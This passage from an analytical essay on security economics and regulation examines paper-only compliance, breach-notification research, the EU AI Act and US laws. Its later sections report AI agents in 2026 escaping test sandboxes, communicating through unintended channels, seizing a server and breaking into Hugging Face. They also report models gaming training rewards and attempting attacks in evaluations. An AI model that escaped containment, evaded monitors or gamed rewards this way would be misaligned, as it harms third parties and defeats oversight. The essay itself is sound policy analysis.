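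However, the team could also spend $5,000 on a policy document that describes the control, and never use it.

| Yearly cost | Compliance | Expected fines | Extra loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $0 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| On paper, inspectors catch 10% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| On paper, inspectors catch 60% | $5,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $105,000 |
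| Control in use | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

If inspectors rarely look beyond the document, adopting a control only on paper is by far the cheapest choice. To change that, inspectors would have to catch more than 55% of the visited teams that only pretend to comply, or the fine would have to exceed $5.5 million. People who learn from experience may respond better to frequent checks than to a huge fine they never see anyone pay.

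Breach notification laws make a company tell people when it has lost their data, but don't require any particular control. The company then has to pay for letters and call centres, and may lose customers. In Gordon and Loeb's model, these losses add to the damage from a breach, but they still arise only if an attack succeeds. A team that underestimates rare losses will probably underestimate these too. Weak results from notification laws are therefore not strong evidence against rules that require a control directly.

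### Notification laws and identity theft

California passed the first general breach notification law in 2002, and every other state had one by 2018. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. The study used identity thefts that consumers had reported to the US Federal Trade Commission, and controlled for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

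This result doesn't show that companies improved their security. Romanosky and colleagues explain that a customer who receives a warning can prevent identity theft by closing an account or blocking new loans in her name, even if the company changes nothing. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) interprets the 6.1% this way. The source of the stolen information is also hard to establish. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained it.

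Romanosky and colleagues avoided the seemingly more direct test of counting reported breaches because a notification law also makes companies report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. Suppose companies in a state have 100 breaches a year and report half of them. If a law prevents 17 breaches and raises the share reported to 60%, the number of reports stays at about 50, and the law appears to have had no effect on breaches.

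Two later studies counted breaches anyway and reached opposite conclusions. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Extra reporting might have hidden a decrease, but it is harder to explain why the study also found no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. It also found that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in IT and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Extra reporting can't explain the drop in breaches, because it would have made them appear to rise. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled", which seems right.

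The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states with similar past rates of identity theft. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by only about 3–5%, while a duty to inform state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Laws that made companies announce even low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%. People who receive many unnecessary warnings may stop reading them, a concern raised by a critic whom Romanosky and colleagues cite.

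A regulator can investigate a breach and recover damages, which an individual customer can rarely do. But Kesari finds that provisions helping consumers limit the harm have the largest effects, and suggests that trying to shame companies may backfire. So the 10% figure isn't clear evidence of better security inside companies either.

### Ten days' newer software

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) examined whether companies in California kept their web servers more up to date after the state's 2002 disclosure law. A web server is the program that runs a website, and updating it helps prevent breaches because its makers regularly release new versions that fix security flaws. Murciano-Goroff used data from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of websites and often records which version of the server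 a site is using.

The main comparison covered about 14,000 firms that used Apache, then the most popular web server. These firms, such as restaurants and clinics, had mostly local customers, so firms outside California had little reason to react to its law. The law led Californian firms to use software that was about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been, or 1.7% of the average age of 19 months. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the reduction was up to 7.9%. The study found no significant effect on users of Microsoft's web server, but the records showed only its major versions, so the study would have missed smaller updates.

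The likely benefit to security is very small. Murciano-Goroff reports that a company's odds of suffering a publicised hack were 18.5% higher for each extra month of software age, but the calculation used the logarithm of age, so the figure applies to software that is 2.7 times as old. On this reading, making software 1.7% newer would reduce the odds of a hack by only about 0.3%, even if the link were entirely causal.

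A specific warning had a much clearer effect than the law. In July 2002, news of a security flaw in Apache led many firms inside and outside California to update, and the average age of their software dropped sharply. Murciano-Goroff left out the preceding period to avoid mistaking this reaction for an effect of the law. Engineers knew from the warning exactly what to install, whereas the law only raised the cost of a breach that might never happen.

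Other studies suggest that some firms spent more. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that companies at higher risk of a breach, and those in states with stricter laws, increased their cyber-related investment. But the paper also finds that insiders profited more from selling their companies' shares after the laws took effect, mainly at high-risk firms and firms that had not increased this investment. Some insiders may have known that security was weak and protected their own money instead of improving it. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* also finds that investment in cybersecurity rose and that risk for shareholders fell, though it fell less at firms that had already taken steps to manage risk.

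### The encryption exemption

A law can also reward a particular control. Many notification laws exempted companies whose lost data was encrypted, and so unreadable without a secret key. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) used this exemption to study hospitals between 2005 and 2008, when encryption use was growing quickly.

The exemption encouraged hospitals to adopt encryption. As a check, Miller and Tucker looked at states that offered the exemption but excluded hospitals from the notification law, and found no similar increase in adoption. By 2008, 57% of hospitals had encryption software.

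However, hospitals with encryption did not lose data less often, and they became more likely to have publicised losses from insider fraud or missing computers. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals may have become less careful about who could open encrypted files, and employees less careful with laptops they thought were safe. In 2006, for example, a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's car that held details of 28,400 patients. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

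Losing an encrypted laptop is usually much less harmful than losing an unencrypted one, so counting losses understates the benefit of encryption. The hospital survey also recorded only whether a hospital used any encryption, not how much of its data was encrypted. Still, a hospital could qualify for the exemption even if a thief also got the key, in which case encryption did more to reduce the hospital's legal obligations than to protect patients. Kesari found about 10% fewer reports of identity theft in states that also applied their notification rules to encrypted data.

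A machine learning company could make the same mistake with its model weights. If a rule required it to encrypt the stored files, the company could comply and still give hundreds of employees access to the key. An auditor who asked only whether the files were encrypted would not find the problem.

### Voluntary and compelled spending in hospitals

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared hospitals that invested in security before a breach with those that invested afterwards. The sample covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Hospitals that invested early had fewer security failures. They may also have been better managed in other ways, although the researchers tried to correct for differences between hospitals that chose to invest early and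 the rest.

Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary early investments achieve more than those made under legal pressure. In one version of the analysis, based on the estimated cost of each hospital's controls, each extra unit of early spending was associated with a 4% lower failure rate where no law applied, but only about 0.9% lower where one did. Spending after a breach had no significant effect in either case.

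A hospital that chooses its own controls may pick those that address its main weaknesses, while one following a law may buy whatever the law lists. But the smaller effect could also come from diminishing returns. If a law has already led every hospital to install a firewall, further spending can prevent less. Kwon and Johnson could not see what each hospital would have bought without the law, so they could not separate these explanations.

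The same analysis provides some of the best evidence for mandates. Among hospitals with no measured security spending, the failure rate was about 79% lower where a law applied, although this advantage shrank as spending rose. The laws may not account for all of such a large difference, since the states that had them may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that legal pressure helps most at hospitals that spend little on security themselves.

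Kroll (2014) describes a similar pattern in another study by Kwon and Johnson. Compliance with patient-data rules improved protection at the worst hospitals, but organisations that regularly updated a security plan got far more from their investments. Kroll, which supplied some of the data, had a commercial interest in the idea that compliance alone is not enough.

### Adoption on paper

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013 to try to find out how many hospitals' investments existed mainly for show. A hospital might install a system but not connect it to others, or not train staff to use it, and still tell regulators that it had the technology.

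The researchers could not observe whether hospitals really used their controls, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The risk kept rising in one group and levelled off after 2006 in the other. By 2013, the yearly chance of a breach was an estimated 38 percentage points higher in the group with rising risk.

Angst and colleagues call the hospitals with rising risk "symbolic" adopters and the others "substantive" adopters. The symbolic group included more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit or in small networks. The researchers argue that such hospitals have fewer resources and face less scrutiny, so they have more reason to adopt practices only for show. But these hospitals may instead have had too little money to keep up with attackers, even if they used everything they bought.

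The study's main finding is that among symbolic adopters, risk grew faster for those that had invested more in security technology. Among substantive adopters, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily be due to chance.

Across all the hospitals, those with more security technology also had more breaches. As in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, they could have noticed more breaches or been more attractive targets. So Angst and colleagues offer a plausible theory of adoption that exists only on paper, but little direct evidence of how common it is. Miller and Tucker's nurse is a clearer example, but only one case.

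Critics are right that hospitals can comply with a rule without becoming much safer, but this is a weak argument for having no rule. Kwon and Johnson's results suggest that a minimum standard helps organisations that would otherwise do almost nothing. Such a standard is easier to set for access to model weights than for data poisoning, because two-factor login and a short list of authorised users are well-understood ways to restrict access. A law that required a specific poisoning filter could leave companies maintaining it long after attackers had learned to avoid it.

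### European rules for AI developers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. High-risk systems include those used to judge loan or job applications. These duties were due to apply to many systems in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

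A lender that had planned to add poisoning checks by the original deadline therefore gained 16 more months before Article 15 requires them. As in the real options model, the lender may benefit from waiting if it expects to learn which defences work. But a team that prepared early has paid for a control its competitors still lack, and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". They must test their models with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the physical equipment that holds them. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

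The general-purpose AI code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55, which binds them whether or not they sign. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to stating which attackers their security should withstand, including dishonest employees, and to protecting their models' weights against those attackers. According to Arab48, the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

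The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal in extreme cases.

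The Commission used its new powers in late August to demand information from developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked companies how they secured their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, used outside evaluators, and monitored models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies.

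These requests set a deadline for a security team even if no attack ever comes. Each must specify the information the company has to provide and state that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December 2026, a compliance lawyer says the requests were not so simple to answer, despite being titled "Simple request for information".

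A written answer can still describe controls that nobody uses. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether an old shared password opens the folder that holds its weights. Someone would have to inspect the company's own systems to find that out.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some experts think it doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes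 from a test and affects the European market. As of October 2026, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. If the sceptical experts are right, the Act may do little to protect a company's newest model before release, when its weights may be most valuable.

AI companies in general showed little sign of changing their practices before enforcement began. Several large developers signed the code a year in advance, but signing does not prove that they improved their security. More than 30 companies had still not published a summary of their training data a year after that duty took effect, even though a summary should be much cheaper than securing a model. Some of them may have been relying on the extra time the Act allows for older models, and nobody has said how many other companies did comply. Still, the missing summaries are a reason to doubt that a mandate does much before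 anyone enforces it.

### American laws and a voluntary accord

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and to follow what they publish. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold for these duties.

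A law that holds companies to their own promises should discourage them from adopting controls only on paper, because a company that publishes an ambitious plan and ignores it breaks the law. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer might advise replacing "we review access to the weights every week" with "we review access regularly", which is almost impossible to violate.

New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, so any changes companies made in 2026 were in anticipation of it. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An auditor can ask to see who accessed a model's weights last month, whereas a reader of a published plan has to take the company's word. Audits could therefore make it much riskier for companies to put controls in a plan without implementing them, provided that auditors examine working systems as well as documents.

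The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. But it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It may still have some influence, because an executive who has publicly promised an audit may be embarrassed to cancel it. A security engineer asking for money would probably make a stronger case by citing Article 55 than by citing the accord.

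### Customers and insurers

Customers can enforce a requirement without a law by refusing to buy. Murciano-Goroff notes that card companies published the first version of a common security standard for handling payments in December 2004. A shop that can't accept cards loses sales the same day, so the penalty is much more immediate than the risk of a stolen database.

Apple had similar power over the virtual fitting-room app described in Ren and colleagues' interviews. But customers can demand a control only if they know what to ask for, and Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covers attacks on models.

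An insurer could solve part of the problem of invisible benefits. With 1,000 clients using a control and 1,000 without it, an insurer could collect the 280 team-years per group required for the trial in the first section in about three and a half months. If the control worked, the insurer could charge lower premiums to clients that used it, and their managers would see the saving on every bill.

However, an insurer learns only about incidents that lead to claims. It might soon discover whether two-factor login reduces ransomware losses, but many clients will never notice that someone has copied their weights or poisoned their data. An insurer also pays only for the losses its policy covers, so it has little reason to reward a developer for preventing harm to everyone else. And if it relies on a questionnaire to check which clients use a control, a busy manager can tick the box and get the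 discount without using it.

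## What AI developers did before and after the incidents of 2026

Companies sometimes stop normal work to improve their security even though no law, customer or insurer requires it. Several AI developers did so in 2026, but that was only a few months ago, so an older case at Microsoft is easier to judge.

### Microsoft's two-month stop

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red spread by itself to more than 350,000 servers running Microsoft software within a day. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look at web servers from other makers. Microsoft now stood to lose sales when attacks harmed its customers.

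In January 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The Windows division stopped adding features the following month, and about 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws. Gates later told customers that the work took nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million.

Windows Server 2003 was the first major version of Windows to follow the push. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, later reported that it had needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over the same time after release. This is the company's own comparison, and it counts discovered flaws, not successful attacks. In August 2003, the push could have looked like an expensive failure, because worms were still appearing and one called Blaster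 exploited a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003.

In 2004, Microsoft made its new security process compulsory for most products and switched on the Windows firewall by default. Both changes could continue even if employees stopped fearing computer worms. Similarly, the AI companies' pauses in 2026 matter less than the changes that stayed in place after normal work resumed.

### Acting on a test result

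In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for its new model, Claude Opus 4, although no one was known to have used a model to make a biological weapon. The protections included filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter control of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the product could help a beginner cause serious harm.

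Both companies had published capability thresholds at which they would add stronger controls. OODA Loop's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes one of Anthropic's, the ability to help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. Thresholds partly solve the problem that a control's benefit is hard to see before an attack. A team can test what a model is able to do, and managers can use the result to tell when a control is due.

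The thresholds may not have been the only reason the companies adopted these controls. Both employed people who were worried about AI, sold to businesses that cared about their suppliers' reputations, and expected European duties to begin in August 2025. The controls also lost them few sales, because few paying customers ask about nerve agents. A threshold tests a company's commitment much more when obeying it would delay a product.

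OpenAI extended the approach to hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, five months before its own models broke into another company. Anthropic had also let government testers attack its safeguards, and in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* it credits the US and UK testing bodies with materially improving its security.

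### A pledge that became conditional

A company can change a safety threshold that it set for itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays a report by TIME magazine, Anthropic promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and believed the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

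If every developer adopted this rule, at most one could be the leader, and all the others could carry on. If each believed that a rival was ahead, none would have to delay, however great the risk. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its position to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. The two companies in Kunreuther and Heal's model face a similar problem, since each should buy the control only if the other does. This argument was just as good when Anthropic made its original pledge, but pausing had probably become much more expensive since then, because the company had far more business to lose.

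Anthropic also publishes a plan for improving its safety, which sets goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says many of these goals will need large efforts across the company. A security engineer can cite such a goal when arguing for more staff. But a goal does not stop a launch, which is what the old pledge was meant to do.

### Moving 150 engineers in April

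Anthropic kept investing in security after weakening its pledge. In early April 2026, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and prioritised it over other work, including research. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features.

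The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Teams could return to their earlier work only after meeting strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer. The criteria are a sensible defence against Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, because a team can't go back to building features just because a few weeks have passed without an incident.

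Anthropic says no incident prompted this effort. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because a new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and employees were using many more AI agents. This is a clear case of a company making a large effort at prevention without waiting for an attack. But Anthropic itself would bear much of the loss if its weights were stolen, so Gordon and Loeb's model would also predict this effort from a firm that had raised its estimate of the risk. Anthropic also published the account a month after disclosing incidents of its own, when it had reason to emphasise how early it had started.

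Anthropic also stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. The company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In February, it had noticed a model learning to collect rewards without doing the work, and had discarded three days of training. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. This kind of check is easier to justify than most preventive controls because faulty tasks also make the product worse. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

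The April effort did not cover the tests in which Anthropic and outside partners measured how well its models could hack. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. In July, it discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had reached the internet because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence. It had taken more care to guard against theft than to protect other people from its models.

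### What OpenAI noticed before July

OpenAI had received several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent obtain forbidden internet access and exchange messages with other agents through an unintended channel. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, an internal server failed under the agents' activity, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet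 again by a different route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

These warnings suggest that invisible danger is not the only reason companies neglect controls, since employees saw the danger at least three times. But the report says that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. The report also promises to settle which teams must join a response and who may stop an activity, which suggests that these responsibilities had been unclear.

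Hindsight makes the warnings look more obvious than they were. The report lists the alerts that turned out to matter, but not how many others the staff had investigated for nothing. Still, the July server failure was more serious than an odd alert, and two days of repairs were not enough. In Böhme and Moore's model of reactive defence, a defender can block one route and wait for the next attack. That is a poor strategy when the attacker tries many routes at once and the next victim is another company.

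Checking that each task could be solved would have taken little effort and might have helped. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these supposedly impossible tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved. Before July, an engineer could easily have seen an impossible task as a flaw in the test rather than a security risk.

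### Pauses and repairs from July to October

The companies' responses were quick and expensive, but OpenAI's first two rounds of repairs did not prevent another escape.

| Incident in 2026 | Discovery and disclosure | Controls added | Cost accepted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal server, 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June, full discovery on 5 July, disclosed in August | Server rebuilt with tighter access | About two days without hacking tests | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
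| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI found its own role on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July | Stronger isolation and much wider monitoring | Two-week pause in some training, largest run on hold until 28 August | Another escape on 20 September |
| Claude models act without authorisation in outside tests | Disclosed on 30 July and 4 August | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | Hacking tests paused, higher-risk training paused for several weeks | Most work had resumed by 31 August, under the new controls |
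| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, 20 September | Disclosed in September | Training without internet access, attacks by OpenAI's own agents to test the defences | Training of the most capable models paused for 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring takes up computing power every month. After several quarters without an incident, a research team short of computing power will have a good reason to ask for less monitoring, much as homeowners let their flood insurance lapse.

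The incident on 20 September came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the model escape. The new controls had therefore not prevented an escape, but OpenAI reacted much faster than in July, when 12 days passed between the renewed internet access and the company's discovery of its role in the attack. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, which would mean that it began on the day of the incident. The September incident was smaller and may also have been easier to recognise.

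OpenAI then made more lasting changes. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, and the company used its strongest models to attack them before it resumed work. According to The Tribune, these models found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of isolation, and OpenAI then made repairs and tightened restrictions. Managers could not easily ignore the findings because training would not restart until engineers had dealt with them. Many of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed could not hold up a release in this way.

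The tests also helped people outside OpenAI by exposing a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers have released a corrected version. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI models, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a trial review. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organizations said they had not verified this.

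Anthropic also made changes in response that could last. It now blocks suspicious actions before a model can carry them out, and requires outside testers to check that their environments are closed before every test. But testers could easily comply with this rule formally without checking carefully. In its account, Anthropic doesn't explain how it will confirm that a small testing company is still running the check carefully after hundreds of tests.

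### Why the companies paused

OpenAI paused development over safety concerns for the first time because of the attack on Hugging Face and evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerous. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest category in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed the company to pausing development at that point.

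OpenAI's own explanations vary. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made the work more urgent. But *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen its defences. The dates suggest that the attack started the response and the threshold added to it. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, before it announced anything about Astra. It did not begin requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools until after 7 August.

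Experts in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) argued in July that the models behind the attack might already have reached OpenAI's threshold for a pause. The first model OpenAI designated Critical was Astra, on 1 September. Because OpenAI assesses its own models, it has some discretion over when to declare that one has reached the threshold.

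Reputation and expected laws could also have influenced developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. This could favour either caution or speed, since investors dislike both scandals and delayed products. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls* discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. On 2 August, European regulators had gained the power to fine developers. Employees added pressure too. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, the head of the technology company Every, says that researchers were seriously worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had thought.

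Anthropic followed OpenAI only in some respects. Axios reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed. It had still paused some hacking tests and training, which the February policy did not obviously require. By the end of August, it was calling for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. This is consistent with its reason for abandoning the old pledge, but it also makes the decision to slow down depend partly on its rivals.

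### Learning from a competitor's incident

Anthropic discovered its three incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed one. It reported them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. This was a much stronger reaction to another organization's security problem than researchers found among the competitors of ransomware victims or the developers who used Docker Hub.

Anthropic was unusually well placed to check whether it had the same problem as OpenAI. It ran the same kind of test, so it had good reason to suspect the problem, and it had kept records it could search. A developer who read about SolarWinds had no equally simple way to check whether her own package had been compromised the same way.

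Meta also reported that a model had escaped from a test environment, according to Axios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unauthorised actions in its own hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

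These numbers suggest that there were many more incidents in the months before July than managers believed at the time. They do not show that the new controls made matters worse, because the companies were searching old records with better tools and were bound to find incidents they had missed. Mills's figure may also include many minor events.

Disclosing security problems can expose a developer to legal action. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

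The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape and learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims. In its report, OpenAI says instead that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI understood its own part in it.

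The lawsuit makes neglect more expensive, which should encourage other developers to pay for controls. It could also discourage them from looking for past incidents, since NPR reports that the state used OpenAI's disclosures. A manager who has read the complaint might prefer a monitoring system that keeps fewer records. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by treating companies that hide incidents more harshly than those that report them.

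### Measuring what a control prevented

Unlike a company that wants to know whether its burglar alarm works, AI developers can run a model again without a safeguard and see what it does. Anthropic ran such a test after the incidents by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, the kind of task it had tried to remove from normal training in April. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

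This experiment provides better evidence of a prevented harm than most security teams get. But it doesn't show how Anthropic's real models would have behaved without the April effort, because it concentrated on faulty tasks, while normal training would have mixed them with far more sound ones. The attacks also took place in a simulation, and the company that ran the experiment had an interest in showing that its investment had been worthwhile.

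OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the events of July and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but engineers designed the system after learning what to look for, and a future incident may look different. An alert would also have helped only if the staff on duty had acted on it, and on 27 June they had not acted on one.

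In another evaluation, OpenAI gave models difficult tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Such results let managers see a benefit before any attack occurs. They could also create false confidence, because Astra may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test. The September escape happened less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result.

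### Protection against foreign governments

The incidents of 2026 were failures to contain models, and the most visible repairs dealt with containment. Protecting the weights from theft by a foreign government is a separate problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised these levels to rate how well developers protect their weights.

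Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, says that better protection would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its defences could not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, so ignorance can't explain why its protection isn't better.

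Anthropic says in its defence that no leading developer has reached the required level. That may be true, and the highest levels could take years to reach even with generous spending. The ratings also don't show how much either company had improved since April. But if each developer measures itself against the others, all of them can remain exposed to the same attackers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says the companies could do much more and should be required to.

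Both companies acted sooner on another threat. On 5 December, they announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public was in no immediate danger, but decided to move their own systems to newer methods faster and to finish in the first half of 2027. According to the Romanian news report *OpenAI și Anthropic avertizează*, the weaknesses do not affect the newer methods that the US government has standardised.

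The companies' engineers therefore know what to install, much as the owners of Apache servers did in 2002. They can also point to a danger in waiting, because the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Researchers will probably hardly notice the new methods once they are in place, whereas stricter limits on access to the weights would get in their way every day.
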